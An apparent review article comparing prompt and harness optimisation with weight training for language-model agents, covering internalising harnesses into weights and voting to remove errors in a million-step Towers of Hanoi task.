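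LoRA probably didn't cause the gap, since Agrawal and colleagues found a similar one when they trained all the weights on a shorter version of HoVer. The choice of algorithm could matter more. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) found that GRPO often collapsed when training search agents, while two older methods, PPO and REINFORCE, remained stable.

With enough rollouts, training can match changes to the harness on search questions. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained a 2-billion-weight model for up to four passes over 18,946 questions, with eight attempts at each. This took up to about 600,000 rollouts, 25 times as many as GRPO used in the GEPA experiment. Training alone then reached the same accuracy as an automatic search over the harness, which needed only about 6% as many rollouts. The evidence is indirect because the model and training method differed from those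 in the GEPA paper. It supports the claim that changing the harness takes fewer rollouts, but not the claim that it reaches a higher score.

In mathematics, training often works clearly better than changing the prompt or harness. Skill at algebra can't be written in a sentence the way a rule such as "search for the wider region" can. In the same experiments, a search over the harness alone solved 0.4% of problems from AIME, an American school contest, while training alone solved 15.4%. *p1* (2026) reports that GEPA's prompts barely changed models' scores on varied reasoning problems.

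*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports a partial exception, in which GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 85.2% to 90.8%. Part of the gain came from matching the expected answer format, such as giving exact values instead of decimals. The experiment used only one optimisation run, so another run might find a worse prompt.

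GEPA has competitors even among methods that leave the target model unchanged. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) reports that GEPA returned its starting prompt unchanged in 86% of 105 low-budget runs. With a larger budget, *GFlowPO* (2026) outperformed GEPA by training the model that writes the prompts, reaching 95.3% on one task compared with GEPA's 77.0%. Both comparisons come from papers that propose a competing method.

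It is unknown whether GEPA's lead over GRPO holds for larger models. Agrawal and colleagues also used GEPA to improve GPT-4.1 Mini by 12.2 points on average, but they didn't compare this gain with RL, and the model's weights are closed.

### Costs in use and transfer to other models

A better prompt takes little compute to find, but the model has to process it on every call. If it adds 1,000 tokens and a service makes a million calls a day, that is a billion more tokens daily, whereas updating the weights adds none. GEPA's prompts are much shorter than those of MIPROv2, an earlier optimiser that fills prompts with worked examples, but they are still far longer than the one-line originals. If a longer prompt shortens the output, that can offset the extra processing. In the MATH-500 experiment, average response time fell by 30%.

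Prompts have a clear advantage when a company changes models. Agrawal and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 Mini with the unchanged prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B. The average score rose by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the gain from optimising prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini directly. HotpotQA accounts for half of this rise. The weights that GRPO changed in Qwen3 8B can't be used in a model with a different architecture, although the company could reuse the tasks and scores to train the new model.

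The effect of a prompt can also be fragile. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal and had it search for additions that lower the score without changing the task. GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10% with the resulting prompt, which mentioned that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. The drop occurred mostly because the model copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in, not because it got worse at mathematics. A misread instruction can therefore lower a score sharply, and some large improvements come from correcting such a misreading.

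### Changing both

Developers can combine prompt rewriting with weight updates. *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization* (2024) introduced BetterTogether, which optimises the prompts, fine-tunes the weights on the system's own successful attempts, then optimises the prompts again. Better prompts produce more successful attempts to train on, and the old prompts may no longer suit the model once its weights have changed.

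Multi-module GRPO extends this to RL in systems that call a model several times with different prompts, such as one for writing queries and one for answering. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (2025) reports that optimising the prompts first and then applying multi-module GRPO improved accuracy by 11% on average over the original model and by 5% over prompt optimisation alone. Better prompts therefore gave roughly half the gain on these tasks, and training gave the rest. GEPA's experiments used the same GRPO software but started training from the unimproved prompts.

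Kim and colleagues let the search change the harness code as well as the prompts. Their method, WHALE, alternates between training the model on its own correct rollouts and searching for a better harness for the updated model. In the search, a coding agent proposes new harnesses and WHALE keeps the best. On search questions, mathematics and chess puzzles, WHALE beat the better of training alone and harness search alone by 7.7 to 10.1 points.

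On the search questions, harness search raised the share of attempts that retrieved a document containing the answer from 27% to 61%, because the harness rewrites queries and sets how many documents come back. Training barely improved retrieval, but it made the model better at reading. When a useful document was present, the trained model answered correctly up to 80% of the time, compared with 57% for harness search alone.

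In mathematics, the untrained model ran out of space in 96% of its attempts. No harness could stop it from rambling, but a small weight update shortened its output enough for harness changes to help. WHALE reached 24.8%, while doing all the training before any harness search reached only 15.6%, almost the same as training alone. Kim and colleagues think that a long training phase fits the model too closely to a harness that will soon change.

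A version of WHALE that could change only the prompts, modelled on *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), scored 4 to 13 points lower, so the rest of the harness mattered too. However, Kim and colleagues picked each method's best point by its test score, which inflates all the results. They also didn't count the coding agent's computation, and they tested only models with 2 and 4 billion weights.

### Searching over harness code

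Researchers also use harness search alone, keeping the target model's weights fixed. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, do the work of a harness engineer. It chose what to read from a folder containing the code, scores and full logs of every earlier harness, then wrote new ones. The system tested these and added the results to the folder. A typical run tested about 60 harnesses and took a few hours.

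In a text classification experiment, the median harness reached 50.0% on the tasks used for the search when the agent saw the full logs, and 34.6% when it saw only code and scores. Adding written summaries to the code and scores barely changed the median. GEPA, which gives its rewriting model much less feedback, reached a median of 32.6%, no better than independent guesses without any search. Omar Khattab worked on both GEPA and Meta-Harness, so this isn't simply a rival group's comparison.

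On separate test data, the best harness scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed one, and used less than a quarter as much context. It also did better on nine new datasets, averaging 73.1% against 70.2%.

The gains are smaller on Olympiad-level problems, for which Meta-Harness built a program that finds similar solved problems and adds them to the prompt. This raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, but a standard keyword search raised it by 3.4 points. Lee, Nair and colleagues describe all five models as unseen, although they had used one of them to choose the harness.

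Their results on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, need the most caution because they searched for a harness and scored it on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 76.4% with the discovered harness and 74.7% with Terminus-KIRA, a strong hand-built harness from which the search started, a difference of one or two tasks. They checked the code for copied answers, but a harness can fit a benchmark in subtler ways. *SoL-Pi* (2026) cites other research in which such methods brought only limited gains on new tasks.

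The same model solved just 58.0% of these tasks in Claude Code. This gap between harnesses is much larger than the one Liu and Han found in their SWE-bench reruns. One likely reason is that many teams tune their harnesses for TerminalBench, while Liu and Han compared general-purpose ones.

*Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with a nearly empty program that can call a model and some tools but contains no strategy, not even a loop. When the program fails, a strong model studies which functions ran and repairs them, working on several failures at once so that the repairs apply broadly. The new code handles routine decisions, such as when to retry or stop, and calls the language model only when something needs interpreting. If a series of repairs lowers the score on a separate set of 50 tasks, the system undoes the whole series.

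They compared the grown harness with a plain loop in which the model chooses every tool call:

| Model | Web tasks, plain loop | Web tasks, grown harness | Search questions, plain loop | Search questions, grown harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.0% | 45.3% | 40.0% | 49.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.7% | 44.7% | 40.0% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.7% | 45.3% | 12.0% | 29.3% |

For the smallest model, running all 50 web tasks cost $7.26 with the plain loop and $0.10 with the grown harness. These figures exclude the cost of the strong model that wrote the code, so the method saves money only if a company reuses the harness often. With 50 test tasks, most scores are uncertain by about 12 points either way, but the web gains for the two smaller models are much larger. Li and colleagues didn't compare their method with GEPA or with training.

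Undoing bad repairs was necessary. In a single run of a smaller experiment on the search questions, a version that never undid repairs rose to 30% on the separate tasks and then fell to 16%, because new repairs damaged what earlier ones had achieved.

### What automatic search means for the Bitter Lesson

In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton favours learning and search over knowledge that people build in by hand. Automatic harness search fits this well, since it replaces an engineer's judgement with many trials. Lee, Nair and colleagues make the same connection, observing that general-purpose agents can beat hand-engineered designs once they have access to the right space of solutions. This is a reason not to write harnesses by hand, but it isn't a reason to abandon harnesses, because the search still produces software outside the weights.

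It also weakens Noam Brown's practical objection that scaffolds soon become obsolete, whereas a company can reuse its training tasks and scores for the next model. If searching for a harness takes a few hours, the company can also use those tasks and scores to find a new one for that model.

The company may have to repeat the search often. In the web experiment, the 4-billion-weight and 120-billion-weight models were equally successful with the grown harness, so the larger model's extra ability made no difference. The harness has separate routines for shopping, forum and map tasks, and these may limit a stronger model to about 45% as well. With the plain loop, success rose from 6.7% to 30.0% as the models got larger, so a much better model could do better with the plain loop than with the harness, as Sutton would predict. Li and colleagues tested no frontier model, so it isn't known how capable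 a model would have to be for this to happen.

Lee, Nair and colleagues think their method of searching for harnesses became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents had improved enough to diagnose failures from raw logs. Better training therefore makes good harnesses easier to find, even when it also makes some of their parts unnecessary.

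## Training a model to do the harness's work

A harness can produce training data as well as answers. Training a model on this data until it no longer needs the harness is called internalisation. If harnesses are a crutch, as Noam Brown says, internalisation should usually work.

In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (October 2026), Jingchu Gai, Adam Block and Andrej Risteski found cases where this kind of training fails. They put a small model in a search harness and called the combination the teacher. Each run of the teacher leaves a trace, a written record of the steps it tried and the ones it took back. They then trained a student, a model of the same size and design as the one in the harness, to write such traces by itself. They tested the student without a harness or verifier.

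### Brackets and box-pushing puzzles

The models are tiny, with two layers and about 680,000 weights, so it took little compute to train many of them and change one thing at a time. In one task, the model writes a string of 64 brackets of four kinds, and every opening bracket needs a matching closing one in the right order. The other task is Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target, here on a five-by-five grid with up to three walls. Each task has a familiar version that resembles the training data and an unfamiliar one. In the unfamiliar version, the rare kinds of bracket become the common ones, and Sokoban puzzles tend to need longer solutions.

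The first harness backtracks. After the model proposes a step, a verifier estimates V, the chance that the model will reach a valid result from a given point. Apart from a small minimum, the harness takes the step back with probability

1 − V(after the step) / V(before the step)

If a push lowers the chance of solving the puzzle from 60% to 15%, the harness undoes it with probability 1 − 0.15/0.60 = 75%. If a push raises the chance, the harness almost always keeps it.

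The second harness, used only for Sokoban, runs a standard search algorithm called A*. It keeps a queue of positions and always continues from the one with the lowest total of moves made so far plus the box's distance from the target. This version adds only the positions reached by the model's two most probable moves to the queue, whereas ordinary A* adds every legal next position.

With A*, the teacher solved 99% of the familiar puzzles and 98% of the unfamiliar ones. With either harness, every student of the same size solved far fewer puzzles than its teacher. Students that learned from traces alone did worse than the original model, which had learned from clean solutions that showed no searching. Students that began as copies of the original model and then trained on a mixture of traces and clean solutions did about as well as the original.

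Gai and colleagues then checked whether they had trained the students badly. Using twenty times as many traces barely changed the results, and longer training added only a few points. Adding clean solutions helped until they made up about 30% of the mixture, but only repaired the damage from the traces. Traces from unfamiliar puzzles slightly raised scores on those puzzles but left the gap about as wide as before.

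The backtracking traces are weakened by their estimates of V, which were much cruder than the ones that guided the teacher in the test. The verifier can estimate V by letting the model finish from a given point several times and counting the valid results. It used 1,000 completions when scoring the teacher but only one when producing the traces the student learned from. The cruder estimates can't fully explain the gap, because it also appeared when a trained classifier supplied the estimates, and A* doesn't use estimates of V at all.

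### Three changes that narrowed the gap

The first change was to make the student larger and keep the teacher the same. In Sokoban with backtracking, the largest students outperformed the teacher on familiar and unfamiliar puzzles. With A*, the gap shrank from 65 points for the smallest student to 13 for the largest, but no student matched the teacher. A larger model can also learn the task itself better, so a large student that outperforms a small teacher hasn't necessarily learned to search.

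The second change was a simpler harness. Whenever a verifier marks the latest bracket as a mistake, this harness deletes the last four brackets and the model writes them again. The student learns to output the deletion marker itself. Gai and colleagues report that the student recovered the teacher's accuracy on familiar strings, but the original model was already close to it. The original model alone scored 94.7%, the best student 97.0%, and the harness with a perfect verifier 99.6%. On unfamiliar strings, the original model scored 65.0%, the harness 87.3%, and the best student trained on its traces 68.0%. The student gained 3 of the 22 points that the harness added, so even a very simple harness didn't transfer well to strings unlike the training data.

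The third change was a longer chain of thought. They tested it on arithmetic modulo 11, which keeps only the remainder after division by 11, so 7 × 5 = 35 becomes 2. Each problem had 20 operations, which a model could work through one at a time. They trained models to write out only the first few of these steps before the answer, and compared each model alone and in a harness. The harness collected 16 candidates for each next step and kept one that an outside check had confirmed.

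With the harness, accuracy was high no matter how few steps the model had learned to write. Without it, accuracy rose sharply between 18 and 19 written steps and matched accuracy with the harness from 19 steps on. Written reasoning can therefore fully replace this harness, but only if the model writes out nearly the whole calculation. The models learned from correct solutions rather than the harness's traces, so the experiment tests what longer reasoning can do, not how well a model can learn from a harness.

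### Why finding a route is harder than checking a flight

Gai and colleagues also prove a theorem about why a student might fail no matter how long it trains. Suppose a table lists the one-way flights between 1,000 cities, and we want to know whether a traveller can get from Lisbon to Osaka. Checking for a direct flight takes a single lookup, but a route may involve hundreds of flights, so we can't tell from any single entry whether a route exists.

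A harness can answer the question with a model that only does lookups. It starts in Lisbon, queries the model about direct flights from there, and marks every city those flights reach. It then does the same for each newly marked city. When no new cities turn up, Osaka is either marked or unreachable. This procedure, breadth-first search, needs at most N² lookups for N cities (a million here) and about three bits of memory per city.

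The student has to answer from the full table without the harness. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. The theorem uses two classes of problems from complexity theory to describe what this rules out:

- TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of gates. "Reasonable" means that the number grows like a power of the input length, such as n² or n³, and not like 2ⁿ. The gates can compute "and", "or", "not" and "majority", which checks whether more than half of a gate's inputs are on. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, these circuits can do everything a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do in one pass.
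- NL contains the problems that a program can solve with only enough memory to keep track of a few positions in its input, provided it can guess and some sequence of guesses leads to "yes" exactly when the answer is "yes". Finding a route is in NL because the program can guess the next city each time and only has to remember where it is and how many flights it has taken.

Finding a route is also one of the hardest problems in NL, since very simple circuits can translate any other NL problem into a question about routes. If TC0 circuits could find routes, they could solve every problem in NL. Most complexity theorists believe they can't, but nobody has proved it. If the theorists are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer every route question correctly in one pass, though such a transformer can easily look up a single flight.

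A short chain of thought doesn't change this. Suppose the input has 1,023 symbols and the model writes log₂(1,024) = 10 zeros and ones before it answers. There are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible chains of this length. A circuit can check all of them side by side, looking for one that the model would really write and that ends in "yes". This adds only two layers. In general, with k possible symbols and a chain of c × log₂(n + 1) of them, the number of chains is

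k^(c × log₂(n + 1)) = (n + 1)^(c × log₂ k)

which is still only a power of the input length, so the circuit remains in TC0. If the chain were as long as the input, there would be 2¹⁰²³ possibilities, far too many to check this way. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to long chains of thought.

This is a large exception, because current reasoning models write a great deal. QED-Nano, the small proof-writing model, averages about 94,000 tokens per problem without a harness, which is enough to write out a search over a few dozen cities. The theorem also concerns all possible inputs as they grow without limit, so a model could still do well on the routes people actually ask about. Part of the harness's advantage also comes from more computation, since the theorem compares a harness that can make up to N² calls with a student that writes only a few symbols.

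The theorem also doesn't fully explain the Sokoban results, because it covers only students that write very little, and those students wrote out their search step by step. It fits one part of the backtracking task better, because the student had to produce each verifier score as a single token, while the harness had calculated it from separate runs of the model.

### A mathematics harness with 85 calls

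Gai and colleagues then tested whether the gap also appears with a real language model, using competition mathematics and Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion weights. Their harness, Branching, arranges calls in a tree. In the largest version, the model writes 64 separate solutions, then 16 new ones that each draw on four of the originals, then four more based on those 16, and then a final one, for a total of 85 calls. The student trained on runs that had ended in the right answer and learned to write all the attempts and the final solution in one output.

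On 500 new problems, a single ordinary call solved about 31% and the harness with 85 calls solved 43.6%. The students levelled off at around 36%. With small trees, the student recovered most of the harness's gain, but its accuracy fell sharply when the tree had three levels of merging. Training a larger set of added weights in the same model raised the student's score by only 2.2 points, and training every weight also made little difference. A student with 4 billion weights outperformed the teacher.

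That last result has the same weakness as the Sokoban result, since the 4-billion-weight model is probably better at mathematics before it sees any trace. The experiment also ran with Qwen3's reasoning mode off, so the student couldn't use the longer chain of thought that had closed the gap in arithmetic. The experiment shows that a small model can't fit an 85-call tree into one output after imitation training, though a model with trained reasoning might do better.

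They also tried Branching on QED-Nano, which had already been trained on proofs by both imitation and reinforcement learning. Trees of five to seven calls, small enough to consider internalising, gave no clear gain over a single call on 300 problems. A tree of 40 calls did give a clear gain, but its traces were too long to train on, at about 1.4 million tokens, more than five times the model's context window. Perhaps QED-Nano's own reasoning already does what a few extra attempts would do, but some runs also failed because a merge reached its token limit. They ran each tree only once per problem and didn't train a student.

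### A model that did better without its harness

Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Training with Harnesses*, report almost the opposite result with a different kind of training. Their student, Qwen3-8B, doesn't copy the harness's output. It writes its own attempt at a problem, and a teacher then goes through this attempt token by token. The teacher is a frozen copy of the original model that also receives the material the harness has prepared, such as a plan for the solution. At each point in the attempt, training moves the student's probabilities for the next token closer to the teacher's. The loss for one attempt y of length T is

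L(θ) = (1/T) Σₜ D( p_teacher(· | C, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), p_θ(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

Here x is the bare problem, C is the prompt the harness assembled, and D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The student gets feedback on every token, including the ones that follow its own mistakes.

They used two harnesses. The one for classification retrieves five similar labelled cases, and the model drafts a label. The harness then retrieves up to five cases with that label and five with other labels, and the model confirms or changes its draft. The harness for mathematics has the model write a plan and then a solution that follows it. The table shows the classification results. F1 is a score that falls both when the model names wrong charges and when it misses right ones:

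| Qwen3-8B | Criminal charges (F1) | Chemical reactions (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, alone | 55.3 | 30.1 |
| Untrained, in the harness | 60.2 | 79.0 |
| After GRPO, alone | 62.4 | 90.0 |
| After harness self-distillation, alone | 69.5 | 90.8 |
| After harness self-distillation, in the harness | 68.4 | 83.6 |

Without the harness, the trained model beat the untrained model with it on both tasks. Putting the harness back lowered the trained model's score by 1.1 points on criminal charges and 7.2 on chemical reactions. In mathematics, the trained model solved 69.5% of problems within eight tries without the harness and 69.1% with it, compared with 66.6% after GRPO.

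One legal case suggests how the harness can do harm by giving the model one-sided evidence. Two men fought with a third, who had heart disease, and the fight triggered a cardiac event that killed him. The correct charge was negligent homicide. Without the harness, the trained model weighed this charge against intentional injury and named both, which earned partial credit. With the harness, all five retrieved cases involved intentional injury, and the cases meant to suggest alternatives were about crimes such as trespassing and theft. The model then named only intentional injury.

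Three details of the experiments weaken the evidence for internalisation. On chemical reactions, GRPO came within a point of the new method without using a harness, so most of that gain probably came from the 10,000 labelled training examples. In mathematics, the planner could see the reference solution in the harness used for training but not in the one used for testing, so the student learned from a harness with more information than the one it was compared with. Zhao and colleagues also report each method's best score during training, which makes all the trained results look better.

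To check what the model had learned, they also had GPT-4o judge 40 samples of its reasoning on each classification task at several stages of training. By the end, 97.5% of the legal samples and 90% of the chemical ones cited a specific past case as evidence, compared with less than 10% after the other kinds of training. But these prompts contained no past cases. Zhao and colleagues say the model had learned the form of the harness's reasoning, not the contents of its memory. The harness retrieved real cases, but some of the ones the model cited may be invented, so a lawyer who needed to check a precedent would still be better off with the harness.

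They therefore say their method can fully teach a model a way of working, such as planning first or checking a draft. It can also teach the habit of comparing cases, but the model then depends on what its weights already contain. It can't replace a live web search or running code, because neither the problem nor the weights determine the results.

### Removing support from the training data

Another way to internalise a harness is to withdraw it gradually. *Harness Annealing* (Yang, Chai and Wen, 2026) does this with agents that answer questions about large code projects. The full harness adds three layers to a basic set of tools. One records progress and detects repetition, another sets a fixed order of work (locate, read, connect, answer), and the last checks the draft answer and may call for repairs. The tools stay in place throughout.

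Suppose the harness rejects a draft, and the agent goes back to look for more evidence. A model trained to imitate this transcript learns to continue after a rejection, but not to notice for itself that the evidence is too thin. The researchers therefore took transcripts from GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, and rewrote them so that the model being trained had to produce these judgements as part of its own reasoning. Training began with transcripts from the full harness, then added transcripts without the checks, then without the fixed order of work, and finally without the notes, while repeating some of the earlier material.

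The table gives scores for a model with 9 billion weights on one benchmark, SWE-QA. GPT-5.5 also graded the answers, on a scale from 5 to 100:

| Training | Tools only | With notes | With notes and fixed order | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9 | 62.9 | 67.3 | 66.8 |
| Ordinary imitation of full-harness transcripts | 16.5 | 60.2 | 61.3 | 62.2 |
| Rewritten full-harness records | 72.0 | 75.9 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
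| The same, then records without checks and fixed order | 77.0 | 76.6 | 76.4 | 76.5 |

After ordinary imitation, the model barely worked when it had only tools. After the staged training, it scored about the same with tools alone as in the full harness. Its score with tools alone was also slightly higher than the earlier version's score in the full harness. The final stage, which used records made with tools alone, did not raise the score further on this benchmark.

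The rewritten records account for more of the improvement than the gradual withdrawal. Training on them raised the score with tools alone by 12 points, and the later stages added five. Another version of the model, trained only on rewritten records made with tools alone and without any withdrawal, scored 72.5 on SWE-QA and 77.5 on a second benchmark, SWE-QA-Pro. The staged version scored 77.0 and 77.7. It also had more training, and Yang and colleagues ran everything with a single random seed, so they can't attribute the difference to the order of the stages. For a larger model with 35 billion weights, the same stages added only 0.4 and 1.4 points with tools alone.

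Liu, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCore*, applied a similar idea to skills, which are written instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of work, such as code review. Agents loaded a skill and then acted in only 3.2% of 3.35 million recorded sessions, so most users got no benefit from skills. Liu and colleagues took sessions in which a skill had helped, deleted the skill's text and the request to load it, and kept the actions that followed. A model trained on the edited records has to learn to take those actions without reading the instructions.

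A second model judged how well the trained models continued 348 tasks without the skill. On a five-point scale, average quality rose by 1.00 point, or 42.8%, for a model with 8 billion weights, but by 0.22 points, or 7.3%, for one with 72 billion. The paper's abstract gives gains of 54.4% and 24.8%, but in the detailed results the 54.4% belongs to another version of the smaller model, which trained only on edited records.

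That other version shows that internalisation can also teach a model to ignore the parts of its harness it still needs. Some skills contain private information or instructions for a particular company's software, so a model still has to load them. Before training, the smaller model did so in 50.0% of the test tasks that called for such a skill. After training only on edited records, it did so in 13.2%, and the larger model's rate fell from 65.4% to 7.0%. Liu and colleagues brought the rates back to about their original levels by mixing in some unedited records of specialised skills, but this gave up part of the gain in quality.

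### Hints that produce the first successes

In reinforcement learning, a harness can help a model that has no successful attempts to imitate yet by giving it hints. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, but if a hint leads to even one success, training can reinforce that attempt. The developer can then remove the hint and test whether the model still succeeds.

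Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScaffold*, built this into each round of training for Qwen3-8B. The model makes four attempts at a task without help. The same model then reads the attempts and their outcomes, and writes four candidate skills, each a short text that covers when it applies, what to do and what to check. Trying out every candidate would take many more attempts, so the training program estimates its value from the attempts it already has. It calculates how much adding the skill to the prompt would change the average log-probability of the tokens in each attempt, and combines the results:

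U = ½ × (average change for successes) − ½ × (average change for failures)

If a skill raises the figure for successful attempts by 0.10 and lowers it for failed ones by 0.06, U is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. When all four attempts have failed, a skill scores well if it makes them less likely. The model then makes four more attempts, with the best skill in its prompt if that skill's U is positive and with no skill otherwise. GRPO then trains the model on all eight attempts.

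Leaving out doubtful skills raised the model's success rate. In a test on fixed tasks, the model succeeded 61.8% of the time without skills, 63.0% when it always received the highest-scoring skill, and 67.6% when it received that skill only if U was positive.

On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, the success rate rose by 21.1 points on the second set of attempts when the first four had all failed. Part of this rise would have happened without the skills, because a model that solves a task 20% of the time fails four times in a row with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%, and its next attempts still succeed 20% of the time. A better test is to train a model in the same way but never show it the skills. That version scored 90.3% on ALFWorld and 41.5% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, compared with 94.8% and 45.1% for the full method and 85.6% and 36.5% for ordinary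 GRPO. Showing the skills during training therefore accounted for roughly half of the full method's gain over GRPO. The weights retained this gain, since no skills were available in these final tests.

Zhong and colleagues also followed tasks that the model did well on only with a skill early in training. Later, without skills, its success on these tasks had risen by 29.6 points on ALFWorld and 65.0 points on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. Ordinary training would have improved success on some of these tasks too, so the figures don't show how much the early use of skills contributed.

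*PATS* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the amount of help as the model improves. Its collection of written guidance starts empty, and a separate frozen model adds guidance for the kinds of task where the success rate is low, revises it where the rate is moderate, and shortens it where the rate is high. This is meant to keep a mixture of successes and failures in each group, so that GRPO has something to learn from.

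On ALFWorld, a model with 1.5 billion weights scored 80.7% when tested without the guidance, compared with 67.9% for ordinary GRPO. Restoring the guidance gave 79.1%, so the model no longer needed it. A version with the same preparatory fine-tuning but no guidance during reinforcement learning scored 73.6%. The changing guidance therefore accounts for about seven points of the 13-point gain, and the preparation for the rest. Poorly managed guidance was no better than none, with scores of 72.9% when the collection could only grow and 68.1% when the model that edited it couldn't revise existing entries, though both results varied widely between runs.

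Training doesn't always move the full benefit of skills into the weights. In a smaller and shorter experiment, Shi and colleagues trained the same kind of model with a fixed set of skills. The trained model succeeded 23.0% of the time without the skills in its prompt and 34.4% with them, while a model trained without skills succeeded 17.7% of the time. The test covered only two games, so the figures are rough, but most of the skills' benefit came from having them in the prompt.

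### Why some harnesses transfer and others don't

The simplicity of the harness probably explains much of the difference. The harnesses in *Training with Harnesses* make only two model calls, and the guidance in the reinforcement learning experiments is a short text. The harness in *Harness Annealing* runs for longer, but the model only has to learn a few habits from it, such as keeping track of the evidence and checking an answer. None of these successes required a student to reproduce dozens of separate attempts in one output. Gai and colleagues also found that, in mathematics, students recovered most of the gain from small trees. But simplicity does not guarantee success. In their bracket experiment, the rule of deleting four brackets hardly transferred to unfamiliar strings.

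Longer reasoning can replace some harnesses, as the arithmetic experiment shows, and the theorem allows this. But longer reasoning doesn't seem to explain the success of harness self-distillation, where the model's mathematics answers became shorter during training. Planning in advance can shorten an answer, but a search has to try and reject many possibilities, so a model that takes over the search has to do that work either in a long chain of thought or in a larger network.

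The importance of training on the student's own attempts is harder to judge. Imitation gives a student little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Harness self-distillation, SkillScaffold and PATS avoid this problem by training the student on its own attempts. But *Harness Annealing* and *SkillCore* used only recorded transcripts and still reported gains, so this kind of training can't be essential for every harness.

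Gai and colleagues defend their use of imitation by citing a proof that it is the best possible method when the student has enough capacity. If so, imitation's failure suggests that their students were too small. But they also cite work showing that imitation can break down when capacity is limited, so another method might get more out of a student of the same size. They could have tested this directly by training their bracket and Sokoban students with reinforcement learning or self-distillation on the students' own attempts, but they didn't.

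The successful methods also gave the student information from outside the harness's procedure. Depending on the experiment, this was a reference solution, labelled cases, transcripts from a stronger model or a reward from the environment. A student can use such information to outperform a harness without learning to do what the harness does, as the student trained with GRPO did on chemical reactions.

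Zhao and colleagues suggest a quick test of whether internalisation is worth trying. The developer runs the harness without the extra information, such as reference solutions or stored cases, and measures how much it still helps. If most of the benefit remains, it comes from how the harness organises the work, and training has a good chance of moving it into the weights. If the benefit disappears, the model will need the same information again on the next request, so the developer has to keep the harness.

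## A million-step task: how errors accumulate and how voting removes them

A model that can do every step of a task may still fail the whole task if there are enough steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n steps in a row all succeed with probability

P = pⁿ

At 99% per step, that is about 37% over 100 steps and 0.004% over 1,000.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has applied this formula to single tokens to argue that language models are doomed. If each token has a probability e of leading away from the correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* quotes his slide, which includes the condition "assuming independence of errors". The Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces a thread in which LeCun wrote that training can make e smaller but can't eliminate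 the problem. He proposed a new kind of model that doesn't generate text one token at a time, rather than further training or a harness.

Critics usually accept the algebra but question the assumptions. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) points out that the formula treats errors as independent and impossible to recover from. LeCun himself has called independence a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes. Only 0.1% of steps then go wrong for good, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. A trained model can make such repairs itself, or an external harness can catch the mistakes.

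### One small call for each move

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took the harness approach to an extreme. Their system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model without trained reasoning, to make over a million moves in a puzzle without a mistake.

The puzzle is the Towers of Hanoi, in which a stack of disks of different sizes sits on one of three pegs. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. When earlier researchers had models write out the whole solution, the models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), but with more disks their success rate fell to zero. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) divided puzzles of up to ten disks into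 stages with a fixed number of moves, but still reported early failures on the harder puzzles.

MAKER treats every move as a separate task. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of all 20 disks, and a procedure for finding the next move. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The model outputs a move and the resulting position, which the harness copies into the next prompt. The prompt omits all earlier moves, so it doesn't grow as the puzzle progresses.

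The harness discards any output that runs past 750 tokens, breaks the required format, or gives a position in which a disk is missing or appears twice. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that the model's long answers were often confused, with errors in about one in ten answers over roughly 700 tokens, compared with on the order of one in a thousand short answers. In one sample, the model misread the position early on, found three legal moves where there should have been one, and kept repeating the same reasoning until it hit the length limit.

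They also found that formatting mistakes were often a sign of faulty reasoning. They had started with a parser that repaired these mistakes, and replaced it with one that rejected any answer that contained them. Constrained decoding, which forces output into a valid format, would have hidden this sign.

The harness then chooses each move by vote, sampling at least three answers and accepting one when it has k = 3 more votes than any other. In the full run, all 1,048,575 accepted moves were correct.

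### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose each sample is right with probability p, and all wrong samples give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for the vote. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is

p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w

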